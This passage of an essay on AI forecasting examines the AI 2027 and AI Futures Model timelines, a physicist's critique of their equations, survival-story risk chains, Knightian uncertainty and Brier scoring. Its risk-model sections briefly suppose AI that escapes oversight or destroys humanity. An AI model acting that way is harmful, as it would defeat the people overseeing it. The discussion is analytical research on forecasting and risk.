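| Large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Work without outside feedback | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
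| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The "anything else" row allows for unknown unknowns. It is a waiting time like the others and can turn out short, whereas Cotra's 10% reserve covered only the possibility that her anchors were much too low.

As with the builder and the painter, the median of the total differs from the sum of the medians. Lifland's medians add up to about 25 months, leaving out the first row, which comes from a separate simulation. The means of the same six lognormals add up to about 68 months. The median total is more than 25 months, and how much more depends on whether long waits tend to occur together.

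Suppose a project has six waits, each lognormal with a median of one month and a sigma of 1. The average total is 9.9 months regardless of how the waits are related, but the rest of the distribution depends heavily on how they are related. Relative spread here means the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| How the six waits are related | Median total | 80% interval | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
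| Independent | About 8.5 months | About 5 to 16 | 0.54 |
| Correlation of 0.7 (in their logarithms) | About 6.8 months | About 2 to 21 | 1.06 |
| Always long or short together | 6 months | 1.7 to 22 | 1.31 |

If the six waits are independent, at least one falls in the top tenth of its range in 47% of runs (1 − 0.9⁶). These long delays push the median well above six months. If the waits are always long or short together, only 10% of runs include such a delay, but in those runs all six waits are long.

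Treating the steps as independent also makes the total time look more predictable, because long waits at some steps tend to offset short waits at others. A single wait with a sigma of 1 has a relative spread of 1.31. Splitting it into six equal parts, each just as uncertain, and drawing them independently cuts the spread to 0.54, and splitting it further cuts the spread more. The forecaster then seems far more sure of when the project will end, even though she has learned nothing new about it.

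Lifland and Jurkovic avoided most of this by drawing the gaps with a correlation of 0.7. The simulation draws a set of bell-curve values with that correlation, converts each one to a percentile, and takes that percentile of the corresponding gap's distribution. In the six-wait example, this restores most of the spread that independence removes. It also makes the median about 20% earlier, even though it raises the chance of a very long wait.

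The simulation converts the total into calendar time. It accounts for AI speeding up research, and for slower growth in computing power and the number of researchers from around 2028 or 2029. Lifland's median with this method was December 2028, 16 months later than with the simpler method. He gave this method much more weight because it models the gaps directly instead of covering them all by raising the required horizon.

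Finally, each forecaster made an all-things-considered forecast, using judgement to adjust for whatever the models left out. Lifland moved his median to 2030, Jurkovic moved his from 2027 to 2028, and FutureSearch moved from 2032 to 2033. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a commentary on the forecast, one reason for such adjustments is that it is hard to consider every factor while working within a model.

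### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model, which has three stages:

1. The first stage ends with the automated coder. The forecaster extends METR's trend and guesses what horizon an automated coder would need, which determines how much effective compute it requires. The model then simulates how quickly a leading project gets there, given its computing power, its researchers and the help it gets from AI.
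2. The second ends when AI can do all AI research without people. By this point coding is cheap, but the project has limited computing power for experiments. Progress depends more on research taste, which is skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.
3. In the third, AI improves itself until it is far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. This may take months, or the process may fizzle out until more computing power is available. Much depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

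Each Monte Carlo run draws one set of parameter values and uses it for all three stages. This makes the stages dependent even if the simulation draws every parameter independently, because some parameters affect progress both before and after the automated coder. AI Futures Project also built in a correlation between the parameters for how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste.

AI Futures Project calculated how fast AI's contribution to research would double if better research taste were the only driver. In 17% of runs with Lifland's settings, each doubling took less than about 70% as long as the one before, which leads to very fast progress. Among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the share was 35%.

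Kokotajlo wasn't sure that fast progress would tend to follow an early automated coder. If the coder arrives late, companies will have far more computing power by then, which might make the later stages extremely fast. If so, the correlation between early arrival and fast later progress should be weaker than in the model, or even negative, and the model's range for the final date is too wide.

AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values are grounded in data and "the rest are intuitive guesses". The 80% interval from a simulation therefore mostly describes what a few people believe and what follows from those beliefs. It is still useful, because a reader who disagrees with a guess can change it on the project's website and see the effect on the predicted date.

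Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjusted the results by hand. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and might underestimate data shortages. He had made a similar adjustment to the April 2025 model and was glad he did. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened his forecast in both directions, which gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

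### How the medians have moved

Even when it came out, the AI 2027 scenario showed roughly its authors' most likely year rather than their median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement at the centre of the story, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but they kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that essentially the whole team thought 2027 was the most likely year or close to it.

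Forecasts published since then use two milestones, the superhuman coder and the automated coder. The automated coder is somewhat easier to reach, so switching to it from the superhuman coder makes a forecast look earlier.

| Date | Forecast | Milestone | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland, horizon method | Superhuman coder | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| April 2025 | Lifland, gaps method | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
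| April 2025 | Lifland, all things considered | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| April 2025 | Jurkovic, all things considered | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch, all things considered | Superhuman coder | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| May 2025 | Lifland, horizon method | Superhuman coder | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| May 2025 | Lifland, gaps method | Superhuman coder | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |
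| December 2025 | AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings | Superhuman coder | About 2032 | – |
| December 2025 | Lifland, all things considered | Automated coder | Mid-2032 | Mid-2027 to 2085 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | – |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | – |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | – |
| August 2026 | Lifland and Kokotajlo | Automated coder, at the fastest feasible pace | Slightly earlier than in April | – |
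| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead, all things considered | Automated coder, at the fastest feasible pace | Before 2030 | – |

The 2025 updates moved the forecasts later. In May, the largest change was to allow for diminishing returns to software research, which made the horizon method's forecast 13 months later and the gaps method's 8 months later. The December model put the superhuman coder about five years later than the original horizon method had. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI helping with research. The rest came in roughly equal parts from new parameter values, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments require. New evidence about AI contributed less to the delay than these improvements to the model did.

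Evidence mattered more in 2026, when the dates moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves Lifland's median to mid-2030 from early 2032, which was itself slightly earlier than the mid-2032 he had given in December. Horizons had kept growing quickly, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. On a plain exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

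By August, AI Futures Project had two more ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the project prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

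Raising the final uplift to 32, as in the full model, adds less than four months to the wait. The present uplift matters more. The wait would be 13 months if the present uplift were 4, the average that Anthropic's employees reported in a survey, and 44 months if it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. A commenter on the update also questioned whether any uplift shows that a company can do without programmers. A tool that makes programmers 20 times as productive still produces nothing without programmers to use it. The full model partly addresses this by simulating which coding tasks AI can do alone, but the simple version doesn't.

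All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is only weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. AI Futures Project admits that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs. Halstead, by contrast, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

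The August forecasts also differ from the earlier ones by explicitly assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company choosing to slow it down. The earlier forecasts were unclear about this, though some of the forecasters were already assuming it. To estimate when an automated coder will actually arrive, a reader has to add time for deliberate delays.

Each new median fell inside the earlier interval, where there was one to compare. Lifland's May medians were inside his April intervals, and the superhuman coder date of about 2032 was inside the May intervals. His April 2026 median of mid-2030 was inside the range he had given in December. It would have been hard for a new median to fall outside these intervals, since most of them span more than 20 years. A few months of news also resolves only part of the uncertainty, so a good forecaster's new median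 should fall inside her previous 80% interval well over 80% of the time.

The December 2025 model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before Lifland's April median date from the old horizon method, and that date fell outside the new model's 80% interval.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same equations and data, but their medians were still two years apart in April 2026. A commenter on the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed out that their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks hadn't converged, even though Kokotajlo's was by then less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Much of the difference comes from inputs that each of them has to judge by intuition, and new measurements haven't yet brought those judgements closer together.

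## What the stated ranges leave out

Kokotajlo and Lifland get different dates by putting different numbers into the same equations. Changing the equations can move the date even further, and a simulation that varies only the numbers won't show this. The AI 2027 timelines forecast is a good example because its code is public. In June 2025, a computational physicist worked through the code and wrote a long critique.

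### A curve that reaches infinity on schedule

The forecast's horizon method put most of its weight on two curves, an ordinary exponential and one on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The physicist found that neither this 10% nor the starting horizon of 15 minutes had a range.

Fixing the starting horizon does little harm. If the true value had been 30 minutes or 7.5, the date would have moved by one doubling, or about 4.5 months at most with the median doubling time. Fixing the 10% matters much more. Suppose the first doubling takes *T*₀ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α. The doublings then take *T*₀, *T*₀(1 − α), *T*₀(1 − α)² and so on, and the first *n* of them take:

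*T*₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As *n* grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches *T*₀/α. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1, that limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028 whatever its starting value. When the physicist used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

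A Reddit user tested the effect of the starting horizon by changing it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. This adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years on the ordinary exponential curve. On the accelerating curve, the extra doublings delay reaching Lifland's 10-year horizon threshold by only 8 months. In the full simulation, which mixes the curves, the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

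The same property means that one of the forecast's widest ranges has little effect on the predicted date. Lifland's interval for the required horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of about 14,000. AI reaches the two ends about five years apart on the ordinary exponential, but only 13 months apart on the accelerating curve, after 28 and 41 months. A reader who sees only the range could therefore overestimate how much uncertainty it adds to the date.

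The simulation varied the first doubling time, with an interval of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the point of infinity 25 to 90 months away. Changing α from 10% to 5% would also have moved that point, from 45 months away to 90, but no run used an α of 5%.

Lifland and Jurkovic thought that doublings get easier because a programmer who can handle a week-long project may need few extra skills for a year-long one, whereas going from an hour to a week requires many. They guessed that going from a week to a year might be about half as hard. Each jump is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the 10% fits the guess. The physicist doubted the guess, especially for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Neither side had measurements of the difficulty.

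### Different futures from the same data

The physicist then fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. One was the accelerating curve, with an α of 8.4%. On the other, the growth rate rises steadily but the horizon always stays finite. They fit the data about equally well, but by 2030 the horizon is infinite on the first curve and a few months on the second. A forecaster can't choose between them from these data, and the full horizon method has even more parameters, about nine.

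Testing a range of values doesn't help if the range leaves out the values that would change the forecast. The "benchmarks and gaps" method began with the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assumed that it would level off at 2.0, and reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 gave similar results. All of those ceilings are above 1.5, so the test left out cases in which AI never reaches that score, such as a ceiling of 1.4.

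When the physicist estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve levelled off close to the scores AI had already achieved. Lifland replied that a ceiling of 0.5 made no sense when known solutions scored 1.0. He was right to reject it, but that means the ceiling was based more on judgement than on the data. In any case, the simulation used dates that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen after looking at the fit, not the fitted dates themselves.

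The physicist drew six curves to show how much room this leaves, and explained why each might be right. The dates below are when the 80% horizon reaches the thresholds that Jurkovic and Lifland chose for a superhuman coder.

| How the horizon grows | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
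| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| The growth rate rises steadily | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The physicist endorsed none of these and didn't consider them equally likely. Mid-2026 has passed, and forecasters still expect the automated coder, an easier milestone, to be some way off. So either the two steepest curves were wrong or a horizon of 1.5 months isn't enough. The last row remains possible. METR has measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but 80% horizons are much shorter.

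The six curves still leave out a good deal of uncertainty, because most of them are based on the assumptions that the trend will continue, that superhuman coding is possible, and that the time horizon is a reasonable measure of progress towards it.

### What the forecasters accepted and what they defended

Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland accepted some faults of presentation and withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve. The argument was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. As the physicist pointed out, this implies slower progress. If an old model was ready seven months before its release and a new one only one month before, the real gap between them is six months longer than the gap between their release dates.

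They also agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. It was partly left over from a version they had built before METR published its horizon data. Lifland conceded that his choice of accelerating function was fairly arbitrary, and that ideally the model would include uncertainty about the function itself. He still found the physicist's alternative less plausible. At first he didn't expect the critique to change his median significantly, but he later edited the reply to say that it might.

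The May 2025 update, which Lifland had prepared before the critique came out, gave α a range and allowed the acceleration to begin later. It assigned about a 25% chance to doublings shortening from the start, a 10% chance to doublings lengthening, and the remaining probability to shortening that begins at some longer horizon. This raised the chance of eventual acceleration from about 40% to about 90%.

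The physicist saw no basis for assuming that the acceleration would start later, because then the recent speed-up in METR's data couldn't be evidence for it. Lifland answered that the argument from difficulty is strongest at long horizons, because going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. The updated models gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland said the chance would be significantly lower, but still above 10%, for someone very confident that doublings don't get easier in themselves.

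The physicist and Lifland mainly disagreed about whether to model effects with hardly any data. The physicist wanted a strong conceptual reason or a check against past data before trusting an equation. Lifland welcomed more checks but thought they weren't feasible for a model that included every highly relevant factor. His position is stronger than it may seem, because leaving an effect out amounts to guessing that it is zero. As AI Futures Project notes, METR's simple extrapolation doesn't account for AI speeding up AI research or for slower growth in computing power, and zero is probably a bad guess for both.

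But each added effect needs an equation as well as a number, and a wrong equation can add more error than leaving the effect out. The physicist checked one equation, the model's formula for how much AI helps with research, by running it backwards in time. It implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. Lifland said that he and Kokotajlo hadn't had time to study this part of the critique. They had only meant the formula to run forwards, but it should still have agreed with their own view of the recent past.

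### When a better model moves the date more than the news

The AI Futures Model's later dates support the physicist's concern about equations, because they came more from better modelling than from new evidence. With median inputs, AI Futures Project's old horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 using the accelerating curve and in September 2028 using the ordinary exponential. The new model predicts one in December 2031, roughly three to five years later.

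Only one part of the five-year difference clearly comes from new data. The 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected, which accounts for about 0.6 years, or an eighth of the total. Their estimate leaves out the strong 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which might have had the opposite effect.

Some of the other changes could not have come from varying the old model's inputs, however wide the range. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, the efficiency of software would grow twice as fast forever. In practice, improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The forecasters hadn't realised they were assuming this, and the model had no rate of diminishing returns for them to put a range around.

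The new equations also reversed the predicted trend after full automation. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model with median inputs, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if better research taste were the only source of progress. Under that condition, doublings get faster in only 38% of the new simulations.

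The forecasters deserve credit for publishing all this. There is also reason to expect more such changes, because the new model's results also depend on its form. When Kokotajlo replaced the model's accelerating horizon growth with plain exponential growth and kept his other inputs, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Plain exponential growth with the faster doubling time seen recently, about four months, gave 2030.

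The far end of a simulated range is the least reliable part because it requires the equations to hold for the longest time. AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's data begin in 2019, yet some simulated runs continue into the 2050s and beyond. The project acknowledges that the further the model runs, the more likely it is to diverge dramatically from reality.

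### Steps that nobody listed

An event chain can leave out a whole step. In Carlsmith's model, a missing route to catastrophe makes the answer too low. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build a chain with the opposite bias. They look a few thousand years ahead and list four ways humanity might survive:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
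- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- With alignment, extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- With oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity.

In the model, humanity is destroyed if all four stories fail. Destruction here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Each story's probability assumes that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 1 in 10,000, and if each has a 10% chance, it is 66%.

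Cappelen and colleagues also try a range, giving each of their four stories between a 5% and a 25% chance. They report a risk of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or 32%. Five stories would give 0.75⁵, or 24%, so counting one story too many would explain the error.

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung objects that the four stories may not cover every future in which humanity survives, and they may well leave some out. For instance, many superhuman AI systems might exist, with the friendly ones restraining the rest. A missing survival story makes the estimated risk too high, so the method gives an upper bound on the risk, whereas Carlsmith's gives a lower bound.

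In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this and are happy to add Dung's case as a fifth story, but they doubt that the estimate is far too high. They compare it to working out whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. He could stay away for some other reason, but that would be surprising. The comparison makes the list seem more reliable than it is, because people have seen many guests miss parties and know the usual reasons, but nobody has watched a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI.

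In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) tries to put a number on the missing stories. A forecaster who knows nothing about them might treat them as one further layer with a 50% chance of success, which halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. If she then learns that this layer contains four separate stories and gives each of them 50%, the risk falls to 0.5⁸, or 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the unknown layer a number or a range.

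The risk falls to 0.39% because the forecaster assigns a separate 50% to each new story. If she had meant 50% to cover all the unlisted stories together, she could give each of the four about a 16% chance, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5, and the risk would stay at 3.1%. Extra ways to survive can only lower the risk, so she can also bound it between 0% and 6.25% if the first four probabilities are right. Grossi is right that nothing in the model helps her choose a point within that range.

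Grossi also shows how describing a layer in more detail can raise the estimate. Some oversight methods use aligned AI to watch other AI, so they can't work if alignment has failed. If these methods account for half of the 50% chance that oversight works, only 25% is left, and the oversight layer has a 75% chance of failing. The risk is then 0.5³ × 0.75, or 9.375%. Grossi calls this a rise of roughly 33%, but the rise from 6.25% is 50%.

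The correction applies only to a forecaster who forgot to condition. Cappelen and colleagues ask for the chance of oversight given that alignment has failed. Anyone who answered that question has already excluded the methods that need aligned AI, so lowering the figure again would count the same problem twice. The example is more useful as a warning about choosing 50% out of ignorance, because the answer changes with how the forecaster divides up the possibilities.

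The layers can also affect each other in ways that a sequence of successes and failures does not show. Grossi imagines a warning accident that leads countries to cut funding for AI research. Powerful AI still arrives, more slowly, but by then people understand it less well and are worse at overseeing it. So when a ban fails, it may be that nobody tried one or that an attempt left people less prepared, and the chance of oversight differs between the two cases. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a safety system prevents an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040.

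### Risk and uncertainty

These problems reflect the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. As Grossi explains it, people face risk when the odds are known but aren't 0 or 1, and uncertainty when the odds are unknown, either because nobody can find them out or because they are undefined. A roulette player faces risk, while someone insuring the first ship to enter an unmapped sea faces uncertainty, because she has no past voyages to count and doesn't know what might sink the ship.

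The insurer can still set a price, and forecasters who work with credences can similarly assign a probability to anything, including the possibility that they have missed something. Someone making a decision may need them to. But the insurer's probability, like that of heads for the coin drawn from the bag, could change completely once the first ship returns.

Grossi separates uncertainty about which possibilities exist from uncertainty about what a choice will lead to. The missing survival stories are an example of the first kind, and the failed ban that weakens oversight is an example of the second. New technologies often surprise people with possibilities they had not considered. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first saw no use for the laser in telephony.

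In Knight's terms, forecasts of transformative AI involve very little risk and a great deal of uncertainty. METR's past doubling times come from measurements, but no measurement gives the odds that the trend will continue. Lifland's range for α is an improvement because it turns a hidden assumption into a stated credence, but the odds for α are still unknown.

### Four ways to allow for what is missing

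The most direct way to account for uncertainty about which equation is right is to run several models and give each some weight. Suppose one model gives an average wait of 4 years for a milestone and another gives 10, each with a standard deviation of 2 years, and a forecaster weights them equally. The combined average is 7 years. The variance is 2² from the spread within each model plus 3² from the distance between each model's average and the combined average, so the standard deviation is √13, or about 3.6 years. Using either model alone would understate her uncertainty by almost half.

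Comparing models can reveal uncertainty that their stated ranges leave out only if the models differ in ways that matter. In December 2025, AI Futures Project compared its approach with several others. Extrapolating the revenue of leading AI companies until it reached $100 trillion a year gave a date of the end of 2031. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can do every job. The two survey dates show that some of the spread comes from wording, because a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do their jobs.

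Reserving probability for unlisted possibilities can help with a missing step, but the forecaster has to decide what the reserve represents. Adding an unknown survival story, as Grossi does, can only lower the risk. A reserve for the whole model being wrong can raise or lower it. Suppose a forecaster has 80% confidence in the four-story model, which gives a risk of 6.25%. The model then contributes 5 percentage points to her overall risk. The other 20% contributes between 0 and 20 points, depending on how dangerous she thinks the world is if the model is wrong. Her overall risk is therefore between 5% and 25%. When a model's estimate is this small, the reserve can easily contribute more to the total than the model does.

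Froolow tried a third remedy, changing the order of events in a chain like Carlsmith's. Such a chain estimates the probability of AI catastrophe but doesn't account for whether people solve alignment first. Suppose catastrophe would come in 10, 30 or 50 years and a solution in 20, 40 or 60, with each date equally likely. If we use only the middle dates, the solution comes ten years too late. But the solution comes first in three of the nine possible pairings, so the risk falls by a third.

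Froolow's model simulates whether catastrophe or a solution to alignment comes first, using dates from a survey of people interested in AI risk. Their median dates were 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for a solution. Allowing the order to vary reduced the estimated risk of catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. Froolow kept the probability of each step at its survey average, so the change came from the model's structure and the spread of dates.

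The direction of the result is unsurprising because the new structure adds ways to escape AI catastrophe but no new ways for AI to cause one. In some simulated runs, the world escaped AI catastrophe because a nuclear war or a totalitarian government came first. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the danger completely. If respondents had already allowed for future research when they estimated how hard it would be to build safe AI, the race counts that research twice. Froolow didn't claim that the new model was better than Carlsmith's for every purpose. The essay's main point, that people examine the numbers in these models far more closely than the structure, holds even if 6.7% is wrong.

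The remaining remedy is to adjust the result by judgement. Lifland did this in December 2025, when he moved his median for the automated coder by about a year and a half, from late 2030 to mid-2032. He moved the 90th percentile by 23 years, from 2062 to 2085, at the end of the range where he had least reason to trust the equations.

Forecasters can use judgement to adjust for omissions that nobody knows how to model, and these adjustments don't always make a forecast slower. Lifland raised the chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years, from 43% to 60%, largely because the model left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. But a reader can't check the size of such an adjustment the way the physicist checked the code.

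Lifland's track record with these adjustments is also hard to judge. By December he was glad he had made the April 2025 adjustment, because the later date looked more accurate to him. But no superhuman coder had arrived, so he was comparing the adjustment with his own newer opinion. The December adjustment did badly by the same standard, because in April 2026 his median for the automated coder moved to mid-2030, slightly earlier than the model's date before that adjustment.

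## Why admitting uncertainty is taken as a sign of rigour

Lifland published the model's unadjusted dates next to his own, so readers can at least see how far his judgement moved them. Many people who write or fund AI forecasts consider this openness good practice. They argue that it lets readers trace a conclusion to its inputs, and that forecasters score best when they give honest probabilities. They also argue that separate numbers for each step show where people disagree, and that ranges show which questions are worth investigating.

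### Tracing a conclusion to its inputs

Luke Muehlhauser makes the case for traceable conclusions in *Reasoning Transparency*, a 2017 guide for Open Philanthropy. To judge how far an analysis should change their minds, readers need to know how confident the author is in each major claim and what supports it. Muehlhauser recommends opening with a summary that links to the details, saying which considerations matter most, and indicating the level of confidence and kind of support for the main claims.

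The kind of support matters because one writer may call a claim "likely" after checking the studies, while another may say the same based on a vague impression from talking to people. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser estimated what some sleep research would cost, then added that the figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. Readers can still use such figures, but they know not to rely on them heavily.

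The argument assumes that the stated inputs actually led the author to the conclusion, and that some readers have the time and skill to check them. Readers do sometimes check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented early results from a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Titotal, a physicist who had earlier criticised the AI 2027 code in detail, explained an error in how the institute had handled a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's own judgement, and the institute revised its report.

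The main objection is that a forecaster can choose inputs to fit an answer she already believes. If she believes the risk is 5%, she can choose six probabilities that multiply to 5%. Her calculation is easy to trace, but it isn't why she believes the answer. Muehlhauser was unusually frank about this problem when he published probabilities that various animals are conscious. He said he had limited insight into why his brain had produced those numbers. He also told readers not to treat his four main assumptions about consciousness as findings, because he had held them before he began.

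Openness also takes a lot of work. The charity evaluator GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation has 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thought most analysts shouldn't go that far. Open Philanthropy's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* similarly argues that near-complete disclosure suits GiveWell, which exists mainly to make recommendations to the public, but not a funder whose main aim is to give money effectively. Public AI forecasts are closer to GiveWell's case, since the forecasters are asking strangers to believe them.

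### Honest probabilities score best

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared distance between a stated probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event's true chance is 70%:

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
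| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |

The forecaster does best by saying 70%. Retreating to 50% costs her something, and so does exaggerating to 95%. In general, if the true chance is *p* and she says *q*, her average score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't reduce *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the event's own unpredictability. The other term is the penalty for stating a probability *q* that differs from *p*, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*.

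Some scoring rules reward false certainty. If a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely were penalised by the plain distance between her forecast and the outcome, instead of the squared distance, her average penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, a convenient baseline. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute now converts Brier scores to a scale on which this baseline earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. The conversion doesn't change the rankings.

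A good score requires more than calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Suppose a better forecaster can identify the quarter of days that have a 90% chance of rain, and the other days each have a 10% chance. She is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.09. Admitting uncertainty doesn't improve a score by itself, and people who could know more score worse when they admit too much of it.

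All this assumes that somebody will score the forecast. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such claims, judged this mostly false, but found it hard to evaluate because AI is so much better at some things than others. The prediction also can't be given a Brier score, because "probably" isn't a numerical probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of maths problems, in 2025. None did, so his Brier score was 0.36.

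The assumption fails badly for forecasts of catastrophe. Nobody will score forecasts if humanity has permanently lost power by 2070, so they can be scored only in a world without the catastrophe, where a forecast of 0% does best. Even there, the penalty would be only 0.0025 for Carlsmith's 5% and 0.0001 for the superforecasters' 1%. The difference is about a hundredth of the penalty for a single 50% forecast, and the scoring would happen almost 50 years after Carlsmith gave his number.

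### Finding where people disagree

The argument about disagreement assumes that people with different overall estimates also differ on particular steps, and that their numbers for those steps reflect their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports an attempt to find such differences. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were domain experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

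The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't what had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

Their other answers suggest that the two groups disagreed much less about whether powerful AI will exist than about what happens afterwards and how fast. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities of severe harm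 from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

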